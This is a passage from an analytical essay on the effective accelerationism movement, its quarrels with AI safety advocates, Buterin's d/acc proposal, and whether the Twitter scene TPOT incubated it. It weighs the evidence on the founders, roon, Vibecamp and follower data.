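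The insult "decel" is short for "decelerationist", and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* says it is presumably also a play on "incel", a word for men who are bitter about being unable to find a sexual partner. "Safetycel" has the same ending. Both words make a view about technology sound like a personal inadequacy, which is much harder to argue with than a claim that the view is mistaken. The writer Molly White complained in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that accelerationists used "doomers" and "decels" to dismiss anyone who pointed to risks.

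"Decel" also spread well beyond AI. Asparouhova describes it as a word for anyone passive and overcautious, with employees of the largest technology companies as the prime example, so someone could be a decel without having any opinion about AI. The essay *e/acc towards what?* objects to the word because the people accelerationists called decels did not necessarily want less acceleration, and many simply wanted to know where it was going.

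E/acc and its critics traded accusations. Verdon repeatedly called effective altruism a death cult, Dodds reports, while one businessman called e/acc a cult. Peter Park, an AI researcher, described e/acc to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose as a dangerous ideology inspired by replacing humanity. In March, Grimes had warned the founders that doomers had formed something like a cult and that e/acc was in danger of becoming another.

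People often fought through quote-tweets, which place a user's comment above someone else's tweet, so the user's followers read the criticism first. The tweets in Know Your Meme's collection give some idea of which posts invited this. @colossusofdoubt's joke had 88 plain retweets and 9 quotes, while Grimes's proposal for aligned acceleration had 207 retweets and 182 quotes. Some people must have been answering her request for other ideas, but even allowing for that, her compromise provoked far more comment than the joke, which took the two sides for granted.

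Jezos thought Twitter's software rewarded the fighting. He told Grimes that the silly, aggressive posts were a way of "playing the algorithm", and later told Forbes that the algorithm amplified the intensity of his online character. This is his own explanation of his success, and he had an interest in blaming the software for his behavior. But it would explain why two people who praised alignment research in conversation sounded so hostile to it in their tweets.

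Some later evidence from Reddit suggests that the hostility had little to do with either side's beliefs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to label more than 300,000 posts, and found toxic language in 30.0 per cent of those from communities polarised over AI, compared with 4.4 per cent of those from general AI communities. The rate was 35.6 per cent in pro-AI groups and 29.1 per cent in anti-AI groups, but it varied so much from group to group that the difference was not statistically significant. Reddit in 2026 is very different from Twitter in 2023, and angry people may seek out polarised groups. But if Twitter was similar, most people discussing AI there were civil, and few journalists wrote about them.

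Eventually, people who had nothing to do with Twitter were also asked to pick a side. According to openparliament.ca, a member of a Canadian parliamentary committee asked witnesses for a yes or no on effective accelerationism. The member described it as the view of Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that the industry should regulate itself. A witness who had read swarthy's original definition would have struggled to answer yes or no honestly.

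### "Keep AI Open" and the firing of Sam Altman

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI held its first developer conference in San Francisco. That night, several hundred people went to an unofficial afterparty, "Keep AI Open", at a nearby nightclub. Its sponsors included Verdon's company Extropic, but not OpenAI. In *The Automation Race*, Roose called the event a coming-out party for effective accelerationism.

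The organisers showed "Keep AI open" and "Liberate AI" on screens, along with anime and video-game images, and hung a large banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Another sign read "Come and Take It" and had a diagram of a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Texan rebels put the same words on a flag in 1835, beside a picture of a cannon that Mexican troops wanted back, and American gun owners have since adopted the slogan. In March, Amjad had argued for open models in terms an opponent could weigh and partly reject, but the slogans recast the same case as defending one's property against the government, or staying alive.

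Grimes, the DJ, told the guests that she disagreed with the sentiment of the party and that people needed to find ways to be safer about AI, according to The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* (2023). Dodds writes that she wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage healthy discussion. She may have been joking, but eight months earlier she had called her argument with the founders a good-natured joust and told them that their tensions weren't real. The party may also have been less wild than its slogans suggested. Roose describes the crowd dancing, whereas The Fader, relying on a local newspaper, reports that only seven of more than 300 guests danced.

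Eleven days later OpenAI's board fired Altman. The board explained very little, so people on X supplied their own explanations. Within eight hours Christian Lewis, an AI entrepreneur, had called the firing the "doomer terrorist opening salvo" and said that they were at war. Whole Mars Catalogue, an account devoted to Musk, said the doomers had won, while Verdon predicted that nobody would ever trust doomers again. Andreessen, who had published a manifesto for technological optimism the month before, posted "e/acc", which Lichtenberg (2023) interpreted in *Fortune* as "I told you so."

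The accusation was plausible, because some of the board members had ties to effective altruism. But somebody familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. By this account, the directors feared that Altman was gathering power inside the company and making himself impossible to supervise. Employees had also accused him of dishonesty. This account is not conclusive either, because an anonymous source close to the board had good reason to make the decision sound ordinary. Either way, Lewis and others were certain of the motive before they could have had any evidence for it.

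Altman fit poorly in either camp. He had toured the world warning politicians about existential danger from AI, and his company's leaders had signed the extinction statement. He had also joked to Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot out-accelerate me", and he was selling AI to the public faster than anyone. After he was fired, accelerationists treated him as one of their own. He returned after four days, during which the board briefly put Emmett Shear in charge.

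Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the crisis had little to do with ideology. He told Dodds that competition between companies would determine most of what happened in AI, whatever the people involved believed. OpenAI's founders had designed its non-profit board to resist competitive pressure, and the board had lost. If Hendrycks is right, the quarrel on X affected how people described these events much more than the events themselves.

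### Offshoots, outsiders and d/acc

By then effective accelerationists disagreed among themselves. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven forks, and in September the X user @tekbog mocked their number by daring a supposed Beff Jezos to name ten. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that e/acc meant using the proceeds of progress to repair the damage it had done. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, believed that building AI was literally in line with the will of the universe. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, looked for an ally and found no conferences or foundations, just memes, blog posts and a loose network of people. Supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova mentions.

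Dodds observes that the camp's supporters saw no need to agree on every point because they cared more about what they opposed. The forks did little to bring the sides together. Each kept the "/acc" suffix, so anyone who adopted one accepted acceleration and argued only about the details.

Some critics refused to choose between the two camps. The philosopher Émile Torres called the argument between effective altruism and e/acc a "family dispute", since both sides expect godlike machines and neither says much about algorithmic discrimination or the environmental cost of AI. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) makes a similar complaint in its title. Its bibliography includes a TechCrunch article on "how to flaunt your AI priors" (one's starting beliefs), published three days after Altman's firing, which shows that even the technology press had noticed people were showing off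 their positions as much as arguing for them.

Ten days after the firing, Buterin proposed a different approach, "d/acc", in an essay called *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential, meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He illustrated this with three versions of a popular cartoon. In the accelerationist's version, a bear chases a man along a single road to a bright castle, so he only has to run. In the pessimist's version, there is no bear and the road leads to a dark castle, so he should stay where he is. Buterin's version keeps the bear but forks the road, so the man is in danger if he stands still or if he runs without looking.

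d/acc means building things that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Buterin's examples include defences against pandemics and computer break-ins, and ways of finding out what is true, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He put his own p(doom) at about 10 per cent, later lowering it to 8 or 9. His programme would give accelerationists plenty to build, all of which doomers could regard as useful preparation.

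Both camps liked Vitalik Buterin's essay on techno-optimism. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said the essay landed in the middle of "a sort of civil war". He thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that posts warnings about AI, had ever shared with approval. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism* praised it as a thoughtful guide to technologies that could keep civilisation safe. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how it combined ideas that people usually think are in tension.

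Wiblin had a theory about why it worked. He suspected that trust in authority was what really divided the people on X who seemed to be arguing about whether an AI might escape human control. Someone who fears an all-powerful government will hate any plan to monitor every large computer, however good the technical case for it. Buterin, who was born in Russia, took that fear as seriously as he took extinction. He described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and visit them at home some days later. The theory fits both bayeslord, who feared global surveillance, and Jezos, who spent much of his time with Grimes talking about monopolies and regulators.

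Wiblin also suggested that everyone may have liked the essay because it did not take a side on the hardest question, whether to slow AI down. He argued that someone who puts the risk of disaster at one in ten thousand will want to press ahead, while someone who puts it at one in two will want to stop. He and Buterin both put it at around one in ten, which he said makes it very hard to know what to do. Buterin replied that speed is not the only thing to decide, and that a delay is only worthwhile if people use the time well. He admitted that defensive technology may arrive too late if transformative AI is five years away.

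Buterin himself explained a further weakness of decentralisation. Suppose one AI is 10 per cent more capable than its nearest rival. If both double in capability every year, the lead stays at 10 per cent. But if more capable AIs also improve faster, perhaps because they help to design their successors, the lead grows every year until the rival no longer matters. In that case, spreading AI widely at the start would not keep power spread out for long. The camps disagree in substance about how AI develops, and a more civil debate would not resolve that.

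Unlike most of the "/acc" labels, d/acc gained some institutional backing. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, set up a defensive technology programme called "def/acc". It paid participants' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, had helped lead the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In November 2024 an Ethereum conference hosted a one-day d/acc summit, which ended with *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Robin Hanson, one of the panellists, had once shared a blog with Yudkowsky.

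### TPOT accounts in the quarrel

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who argued about AI on Twitter, and hardly any of it shows that they were part of TPOT. Jezos told Grimes that e/acc was born in "weird twitter spaces" late at night, a description that could fit several communities. Neither Roose nor Dodds mentioned TPOT in explaining the movement. Roose traced it to Land and two older groups of technological enthusiasts, the Transhumanists and the Extropians, while Dodds set it against effective altruists and rationalists.

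TPOT members had no tag to put in their display names, and some valued illegibility, so a reporter could easily have quoted one without knowing it. To find out how the group divided, somebody would have to list the accounts that belonged to it before ChatGPT and read what each posted about AI in 2023. The Community Archive has some of those tweets, but people who came to regret insulting strangers that year may have been less willing to donate theirs.

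## Three views of TPOT's part in effective accelerationism

Hardly anyone has argued directly about TPOT's part in effective accelerationism (e/acc). People mention it while describing a festival, a podcast or their own conversion, so the three views have to be assembled from scattered remarks, and the people who made those remarks might not accept them. On the incubator view, TPOT gave e/acc its first audience and its scorn for AI safety. On the neighbour view, the two shared little more than a platform. On the plural view, people in TPOT held every opinion about AI and continued to do so.

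### The incubator view

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. TPOT gathered people who had become disillusioned with the rationalists and effective altruists.
2. Its members admired jokes, hints and moods more than explicit argument.
3. People like that would enjoy a joke at effective altruism's expense, and would feel no duty to refute the arguments about AI risk before laughing.
4. E/acc's founders found their first supporters among them.
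5. Without TPOT, therefore, e/acc would have had no early audience, or a much less scornful one.

The disillusionment is the best documented part, since Burton's article in The New Atlantis is largely about it. Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot* also reports that many participants were once rationalists or effective altruists, though neither source gives a count.

Know Your Meme reproduces an example of TPOT's humour, a 2019 tweet that eigenrobot, a prominent TPOT account, still had pinned in June 2023. In the tweet, a nerd announces that studies show he is right. The narrator replies that they have never read a book and base their entire worldview on "gnosis", meaning direct spiritual knowledge, and the nerd's glasses fall off. The joke works against anyone who argues the way LessWrong taught, including anyone with a long argument about AI.

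bayeslord described a similar attitude in the March 2023 Space that diyhpl.us transcribed. The founders were busy and did not want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals", so they simply published their principles and trusted sympathetic readers to recognise them. It turned out that "minimizing legibility" had also left critics with less to attack. TPOT's old guard had valued illegibility for much the same reason. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the word had travelled a long way by then. Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, lists "legibility" among the rationalist terms that leaked into Silicon Valley at large, and jokes that it might as well appear in marketing plans for AI hardware. bayeslord could have learned it from almost any colleague.

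A better argument for the incubator view is that e/acc's founders and post-rationalists such as Alterman both complained that effective altruism made people miserable. That complaint has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, so someone who had spent years feeling guilty about every evening off could applaud e/acc without having any opinion about machine learning.

The same point also leaves a gap in the argument, because that complaint does not by itself lead to scorn for AI safety. A defender could reply that people can laugh at doomers and still worry in private, and that the laughter makes others embarrassed to admit the same worry. That is plausible, but nobody in Burton's article describes behaving this way. bayeslord said that "a lot of people" already held e/acc's beliefs but did not say who they were, so the claim about the first supporters depends on evidence about particular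 accounts.

### The charge against rationalist blogs

A related accusation does not involve TPOT. Han reports that some critics treat rationalist blogs as a "trapdoor" to neoreaction (NRx), the anti-democratic movement that grew up around Curtis Yarvin's writing, and, more recently, to e/acc. Han does not name these critics or agree with them. Han thinks rationalists have this reputation because anyone can call themselves a rationalist, a few self-described rationalists take Nick Land seriously, and outsiders judge the rest by those few. In the 2024 reader survey of Scott Alexander's blog, which Han considers the closest thing to a census of the community, about 20 per cent of respondents identified as libertarian, compared with 35 per cent as liberal and 30 per cent as social democratic.

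Those figures make it unlikely that the blogs turn most of their readers into radical free-marketeers. But e/acc began with only four people, so the blogs could have played a part in its origins even if they converted very few readers. Han explains how the blogs got their bad reputation, but that doesn't settle whether any of e/acc's founders came to it through the blogs.

The blogs could also have produced accelerationists by repelling readers. Jezos says he wanted to counter the pessimism of people who had read too much LessWrong. If so, LessWrong did lead to e/acc, but not really in the way the critics mean. Readers argued about a similar idea in the comments on *what is up with e acc*, a LessWrong post from 2026. One thought e/acc had kept EA's way of thinking but changed a single value, and so concluded that very powerful AI would be good even without much work on safety. Another suspected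 that the founders had borrowed only the name, since apparently no one in e/acc had ever used a spreadsheet to work out the most efficient way to accelerate. Someone else replied that Jezos would not need to, because he thinks the most efficient way already emerges through competition. That seems right, and it suggests that e/acc got a target and the word "effective" from EA, but not a method.

### The neighbour view

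Writers who trace e/acc to other sources explain the movement without mentioning TPOT, though they don't generally deny that TPOT helped. The neighbour view therefore rests mostly on their not mentioning it.

Verdon traces the thinking behind e/acc to his childhood, long before Twitter. In the 2024 Space that AlphaGrowth transcribed, he said that since he was seven or eight he had been following a plan to learn the laws of physics, use them to find the technology that could do most for the growth of civilisation, and then build it. He presented e/acc as a way to spread that attitude. He had a company to promote and may well remember his childhood as more orderly than it was, but he had been a theoretical physicist and then a quantum computing engineer, and the July 2022 principles read like the work of someone with that background.

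On this view, the audience also existed already. In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova describes how people in technology reacted when the public turned on them after the 2016 American election. Some began reading Land and Yarvin. Others took up "progress studies", which the economist Tyler Cowen and the company founder Patrick Collison proposed in 2019 as a study of how living standards rise. Others became heavily involved in San Francisco politics. Asparouhova thinks they all wanted concrete plans instead of a vague faith that things would improve. A movement that told them to build something could recruit from any of these groups without meeting any post-rationalists.

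Marc Andreessen had formed his opinions independently. He told the founders in March 2023 that the trouble with the past 50 years had been too little change, and that the world needed more technology and growth as fast as possible. "Is that e/acc?" he asked, and Jezos answered, "Nailed it." Later that year Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, told Santiago Cortés that the people most attached to the label tended to define themselves as founders or "builders". A 2026 retrospective, *the slow death of the accelerationist*, describes e/acc's followers as a mixture of startup founders, far-right posters and venture capitalists. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces the ideas back to the Extropians' mailing lists, whose members discussed nanotechnology, mind uploading and the settlement of space. Molly White, in Citation Needed, sees little to trace, because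 she thinks both EA and e/acc put a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's "same old impulses".

The weakest part of this view is the idea that e/acc came from Nick Land's readers. swarthy quoted Land, but when Land came up in the March 2023 conversation, Andreessen warned that he was no expert before offering to "channel my inner Nick Land", and said he hadn't yet read Deleuze. The people who had read Land longest did not recognise e/acc as theirs. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls it embarrassing that the movement had removed all revolutionary sentiment from accelerationism, and notes how annoyed its leaders became when anyone grouped them with earlier accelerationists. One LessWrong commenter described e/acc as a meme that lets wealthy techno-optimists "steal aura" from Land. The neighbour view could still be right, because Land's essays were online and people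 could quote them without belonging to any community.

A bigger problem for this view is that someone can have a job and also belong to a Twitter circle. An engineer at Google could work on quantum computers during the day and swap jokes with post-rationalists in the evening. Showing that e/acc's founders were engineers who liked physics therefore doesn't show that they were outside TPOT.

### The plural view

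People inside TPOT mostly say it has no shared opinions to pass on. mattiasinspace calls the circle "diverse in viewpoints but united around common norms of behaviour". In June 2023, when doomers and accelerationists were already quarrelling, the TPOT poster @VividVoid_ told a critic of Vibecamp that the only criterion for belonging was that "you resonate with us and what we're creating", which required no particular view of AI.

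Some of what TPOT members did later also fits this view. The programme at Vibeclipse, a gathering for the April 2024 solar eclipse, included discussions of AI's existential risk alongside grappling classes, a craft station and a tournament of healing methods. That October, *tpot lore & canon* (christineist, 2024) gave a long list of what a person might need to know to follow the scene. The list includes existential risk, effective altruism, Yudkowsky, Nick Land, NRx and Yarvin, and even Emmett Shear's few days in charge of OpenAI, but it has no entry for e/acc. christineist warns that the list does not represent everyone, but somebody who regarded e/acc as TPOT's most famous product would probably have included it.

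The best argument for the plural view is that TPOT had no leader, creed or membership list, so it could not adopt a position on AI or expel anyone who disagreed. Two people who followed each other could hold opposite views about the risk of extinction from AI and go on discussing meditation.

But groups without a creed can still change their minds. If the most popular accounts start mocking people who worry about AI, the worriers may stay but stop talking about it, and the circle will then look more united than it is. "Common norms of behaviour" could have this effect if one of the norms is that nobody should be too earnest. The plural view also risks becoming true by definition. mattiasinspace's favourite saying about TPOT is that it is "the part where you are", with its centre everywhere. Nothing could count as being outside a group like that, so it will always contain every opinion. Even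 a circle in which 95 people in 100 scorn AI safety is mixed, strictly speaking. To make a claim that evidence could contradict, a defender of the plural view has to choose a set of accounts and say roughly how their opinions were divided and whether the proportions changed.

None of these three writers was discussing where e/acc came from. Like the incubator view, the plural view is a reconstruction.

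### What counts as incubating

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "incubate". In the strict sense, a scene incubates a movement if it supplies people, ideas or an early audience, and the movement would not have arisen, or would have been clearly different, without them.

A scene can incubate a movement without its members agreeing with it, let alone being to blame for it. Suppose four amateur beekeepers from different countries meet in an online beekeeping circle, get into the habit of talking late at night, and after a year found a movement to abolish daylight saving time. The circle incubated that movement because the founders would otherwise never have met, even though the movement has nothing to do with bees and most of the other beekeepers like the light evenings that daylight saving time brings.

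Now suppose the four founders had worked in the same office and complained about the clocks over lunch for years before any of them kept bees. They would have started the same campaign anyway, so the beekeeping circle contributed nothing, even though all four belonged to it. Likewise, a list showing that all of e/acc's founders were in TPOT would not by itself show that TPOT contributed to e/acc. The founders would also have to have met there, or picked up something there that they could not easily have got elsewhere.

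In another version, four strangers start the campaign without any beekeepers' help. Newspapers cover it, and a year later 2,000 beekeepers add a clock to their profiles. The beekeepers may now be most of its supporters and the reason most people have heard of it. But they did not incubate it, because it had its name, arguments and insults before they arrived. They may later change the campaign, which would be a different kind of influence.

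Any assessment of TPOT's part therefore depends heavily on who counts as early. A sensible cut-off is the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, since e/acc was still tiny until then. A few dozen enthusiastic people from TPOT could have mattered a lot in the summer of 2022, but thousands who added the e/acc tag in late 2023 would count only as later fans.

The strict sense also excludes some things without which e/acc might never have existed. Twitter provided the software, Google a dull place to work, and effective altruism a target for mockery. These contributions differ from supplying people, ideas or an audience. If they counted, nearly everything in Silicon Valley would have incubated e/acc.

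There may also have been little to incubate. *what is up with e acc* suggests that the movement "barely exists", and that critics who find it upsetting and journalists who want an opponent for AI safety make it look more solid than it is. The few e/acc supporters its author had met each had "highly unorthodox views". However, the post is a poor guide to 2022, because it dates from 2026, when commenters were calling e/acc a dead meme and one remembered large London meetups that had since stopped. But if e/acc was never much more than a name, a mood and a handful of accounts, a small circle could easily have supplied most of it.

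### Three kinds of hostility to AI safety

The second claim of the incubator view is about hostility to AI safety. "Anti-safety sentiment" can mean at least three things: rejecting the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, opposing regulation or a pause, or scorning safety research or the people who do it.

bayeslord combined these in an unusual way in the tweet about wanting "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose", where bayeslord also wrote that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". "Apocalyptoids" manages to reject the fear of extinction and insult the people who have it in a single word. "The power hungry" presumably covers those who want to control AI through regulation, judging by bayeslord's complaints elsewhere about licences for chips. Yet the research itself gets praise. Asked simply whether e/acc was against AI safety, bayeslord could truthfully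 have said yes or no.

The praise in bayeslord's phrase covers only the parts of alignment that resemble ordinary engineering. Engineers make a database reliable by watching how it fails and repairing it, but that method fails if, as Yudkowsky fears, there is no second try. The phrase leaves out the part of alignment that only makes sense if those who warn of an AI apocalypse have a point.

Jezos has argued against that part. In the 2024 Space he said that no one could design Apple's headset alone, so a large company is already more intelligent than any one person, yet trade and competition keep companies in line without a central authority. But companies consist of people and need customers, so they have a strong interest in human survival, which an AI might not have. In the same conversation he claimed that safety experts wanted a law requiring every company to have an AI safety department,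 so that "big AI safety" could sell more AI safety. That is a criticism of regulation and an insult to researchers, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

Other people hold one of these attitudes without the rest. One commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post, who identifies as "pro-AI" but not quite e/acc, can't rule out a catastrophe, considers safety research very important and would more or less accept rules requiring certain safety practices, but will not accept a ban, "come what may". Someone else could dismiss extinction as science fiction and still want strict laws about what chatbots may say to children.

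Scorn in particular can spread without anyone changing their estimate of the danger. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a 2026 interview with an observer of Silicon Valley named Jasmine, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, shorthand for a pessimist with "low agency". People can pick up this judgement of character at parties, and it seems to have outlasted e/acc, which had few followers left by then. If TPOT contributed anything to hostility towards AI safety, it was most likely scorn, because a circle built on in-jokes is much better suited to deciding who is embarrassing than to settling policy questions such as whether governments should license chips.

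### Which views can be true together

The neighbour and plural views are compatible. If e/acc developed outside TPOT, people in TPOT could have kept disagreeing with each other about AI, as they did about other subjects.

The incubator and plural views are also compatible. A handful of people in one corner of TPOT could have founded e/acc, or cheered it on in its first weeks, while people elsewhere in TPOT ignored it or argued against it. The two views conflict only if the incubator view includes the claim that TPOT as a whole turned against AI safety.

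The incubator and neighbour views are the two that really conflict, though more in their conclusions than in their premises. Engineers, physics and passages borrowed from Land could have supplied all of e/acc's ideas while TPOT supplied the early audience, and in the strict sense an audience is enough. Defenders of the neighbour view therefore have to show that e/acc had other sources and also that TPOT's contribution, if any, made no clear difference.

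Four kinds of evidence can help decide between them.

| | If TPOT incubated e/acc | If TPOT was only a neighbour | If TPOT stayed plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People:** did the founders and first supporters belong to TPOT? | Several did, and met through it | Few did, or they met some other way | Some may have, but so did e/acc's opponents |
| **Style and ideas:** where did the jokes and doctrines come from? | Habits found in TPOT and rare elsewhere | Physics, Land and general internet humour | Either is possible |
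| **Opinions:** what did TPOT's members think about AI safety? | Scorn was common before e/acc, or soon after | No particular pattern | They disagreed before ChatGPT and afterwards |
| **Spread:** who carried e/acc to a wider public? | TPOT accounts did so in the first months | Investors, founders and journalists did | Either is possible |

Evidence of how e/acc's founders met could do the most to settle whether TPOT incubated the movement. If they would not have met without TPOT, then TPOT incubated e/acc, even if all of the movement's ideas came from physics. If they met some other way, the case for TPOT as an incubator depends on whether e/acc borrowed ideas from TPOT or found an audience there in the second half of 2022. TPOT members' opinions about AI in 2024 do not show how e/acc began.

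## Whether the same people belonged to both scenes

No known record shows any of e/acc's four founders calling themselves part of TPOT. This is weak evidence that they weren't, because even people who plainly led TPOT denied belonging to it. There are a few personal links between the two scenes, some much better supported than others. A link is documented if a tweet or other record from the time shows it, self-reported if someone involved described it later, and hearsay if it comes only from someone else.

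### The four founders

The best documented link is between the founders themselves. When @creatine_cycle tagged the other three on 31 May 2022 and @zestular replied with a name for the movement, they obviously knew each other already. The screenshots don't show who else they talked to. Neither @zestular nor @creatine_cycle seems to have left an account of how they found the late-night conversations, so two of the four founders apparently don't have even a self-reported link to TPOT.

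Beff Jezos and bayeslord have both described those conversations. But in both the 2023 transcript from diyhpl.us and the 2024 one on AlphaGrowth, Jezos explained how the group met without mentioning TPOT or the post-rationalists.

He may have had reasons to leave them out. In 2023 he was speaking to Marc Andreessen and an audience of technology people, who would have been more impressed by frustrated engineers than by a circle known for meditation and in-jokes. But he had little reason to hide any post-rationalist friends, since he admitted to socialising with effective altruists, whose movement he mocked. When Andreessen asked what might turn the quarrel over AI violent, Jezos said that e/accs and effective altruists went to the same parties and that "it's all good". This is his own account, with no names or places, and it concerns effective altruists, not TPOT, although some people were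 both.

By 2024 Jezos had moved to Silicon Valley and made "all sorts of acquaintances" there, and strangers recognised him in the streets of San Francisco. Some of those acquaintances probably had ties to TPOT, but people he met after e/acc made him famous can't have helped him start it.

The most useful evidence would be a list of whom the founders followed and replied to in early 2022, but for Jezos much of it may be gone. He said on AlphaGrowth that he had registered his first account, @BasedBeff, with a disposable email address. Twitter locked him out over tweets claiming that COVID came from a laboratory and told him to delete one, but he couldn't log in to do so. He never got the account back, so he can't download its history. To find out whom @BasedBeff talked to before the launch, researchers will probably have to search other people's archives for their side of the conversations.

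### roon

roon (@tszzl), a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, has the clearest place in TPOT of anyone with a recorded opinion of e/acc. christineist's 2024 list of TPOT lore includes him and "shape rotators vs wordcels", a pair of terms he coined in late 2021. Shape rotators are good at visual and mathematical thinking, while wordcels are good with words. xiqo counts his account among the important ones in the scene.

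roon's own account agrees with theirs. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, interviewed him in 2024, and The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty* republished the conversation. roon recalled that post-rationality was becoming popular when he first got on Twitter, and that it was "a funny thing to become a part of" because he had never considered himself a rationalist. He liked the post-rationalists' doubts about scientific institutions, many of whose findings nobody could reproduce, and their view that there is no formula for discovering the truth. His link to TPOT is therefore both self-reported and confirmed by insiders, which is more than anyone can say for e/acc's founders.

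roon rejected e/acc in March 2024, during an argument that the blogger thezvi reproduced at length in *read the roon*. roon had tweeted that artificial general intelligence would arrive even if he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman dropped dead, so people should stop worrying about it and focus on things they could control. Connor Leahy, a campaigner for AI safety, replied that this was surrender presented as wisdom. Leahy called e/acc the most cartoonish example of the same thing, an ideology that looks powerful but advocates submission to something stronger. roon answered that he was not "e/acc" and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win".

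That rejects e/acc's doctrine as well as its name, since the founders' *Notes* relied on evolutionary competition to solve problems. In the same reply he said that after OpenAI's board fired Altman, he had reminded people that alignment research was vital. He had also raised concerns about particular releases with the company's leaders, but decided each time that he had been wrong to worry.

Even so, roon shared a good deal with the accelerationists. He thought AI would arrive soon and turn out well, and he put the chance of it causing human extinction below 1 per cent, according to the host's summary on The Cognitive Revolution. Yet he endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, calling it a very low bar. Sorting Twitter accounts by optimism about AI would probably put him with e/acc, even though he didn't call himself that.

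As an OpenAI employee, he had good reason to distance himself from e/acc by 2024, so his denial doesn't prove what he thought in the summer of 2022. But when Shapira asked whether he belonged to any movement, such as the effective altruists or accelerationists, he said "Not super", then volunteered that he had once considered himself an effective altruist and had called himself a neoliberal on Twitter. If he had also spent a few months as an e/acc, this would have been a natural moment to mention it.

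No evidence shows what contact, if any, he had with the founders before the launch. He remembers the "insane" energy of Twitter during the pandemic, when clever people stuck indoors joked and talked in Spaces, but doesn't say whose. Jezos used roon's vocabulary in 2024, when he complained that "wordcels" who wrote about AI safety should not have all the power. But Shapira says everyone in the technology industry was talking about shape rotators and wordcels by then, so Jezos could have picked up the term without meeting anybody in TPOT.

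roon shows that a prominent TPOT figure could help build AI at a leading company and still dislike e/acc. He is only one person, and much better known than most of TPOT, so he says little about how common that combination was.

### Rao, Andreessen and Burja

Venkatesh Rao, whose blog Ribbonfarm became part of TPOT's founding story, worked briefly with Andreessen at the investment firm a16z in 2014 and 2015. Rao reports this himself, but much of the association was public at the time. He recalls that joking with Andreessen on Twitter quickly tripled his following. Andreessen later put "e/acc" in his display name, so his connection to Rao might look like a link between the scenes.

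The link was early and rather indirect. Rao's job ended about seven years before e/acc began, and he says he was never part of TPOT. He and Andreessen have since diverged politically but remain cordial. Rao decided to quit Twitter once it was clear that Elon Musk would buy it, while Andreessen was still asking e/acc's founders in 2023 whether his opinions counted as e/acc. Jezos is three steps from the post-rationalists, through Andreessen and then Rao, but a chain that short probably connects most people who spent a decade on technology Twitter.

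Any influence along this chain ran from Andreessen to TPOT. Rao credits him with the "tweetstorm", a series of connected tweets that let people argue at length on a platform built for short remarks. Rao adopted the form, and Visakan Veeraswamy, who posts as @visakanv, turned it into a sprawling web of threads that quoted one another. xiqo describes Veeraswamy's threading as arguably TPOT's characteristic way of posting. So Andreessen, who later supported e/acc, had helped shape how TPOT wrote years before e/acc existed.

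The political scientist Samo Burja is a different kind of documented link. He is on christineist's list, and The New Atlantis quotes his weary reaction to the launch, so at least one person known in TPOT noticed e/acc. But reacting to e/acc doesn't show that someone belonged to it. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, also reacted, calling the accelerationists "absolutely bonkers". The list is also a poor test of membership, since it includes H. P. Lovecraft, who died in 1937.

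### Vibecamp and shared houses

The first Vibecamp took place in spring 2022, about when the founders were probably turning their conversations into a doctrine. The published recollections don't place any of them there. If two of them had met at the camp, or had tried out their ideas on other campers, that would be solid evidence for the incubator view.

Shen, who went to the second Vibecamp in 2023, lists the sorts of people one might meet there, including post-rationalists, gamers, furries and "AI enthusiast/doomer". This first-hand impression suggests that both attitudes to AI were present, but an AI enthusiast need not support e/acc, and Shen doesn't mention the movement. mattiasinspace remembers discussions of AI's existential risk, but there is no report of an accelerationist attending.

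e/acc also had gatherings of its own, such as the London meetups recalled in the comments on *what is up with e acc*, so people who wanted to meet other accelerationists didn't have to go to a TPOT festival to do it.

Some TPOT members went on to live near each other. In *deriving strands of discourse from a single tweet*, xiqo traces this from online groups during the pandemic, through short camps, to longer-lasting communities such as Fractal in New York and xiqo's own project, Portal. The first conference for TPOT's community builders took place in 2023. That year one of them, Rich, used a chart to encourage others to aim for larger groups and longer stays. No published account, even a secondhand one, places an e/acc founder in any of these communities. Most of this activity also came after e/acc launched, so living together in 2024 could explain a friendship between the scenes but not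 the origin of e/acc.

### Maps of who follows whom

These stories involve perhaps a dozen people. Counting how many accounts belonged to both scenes would require data on thousands of accounts, and the Community Archive is the obvious place to start. According to anantham, the map-tpot project analyses 6.9 million tweets and 12.3 million likes from the archive, along with records of who follows whom.

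Replies show who talked to whom and when. Follows show whose tweets a person chose to see. Likes may be the most interesting for e/acc because they can reveal the taste of people who never post, such as someone in TPOT who enjoyed jokes about doomers but kept quiet.

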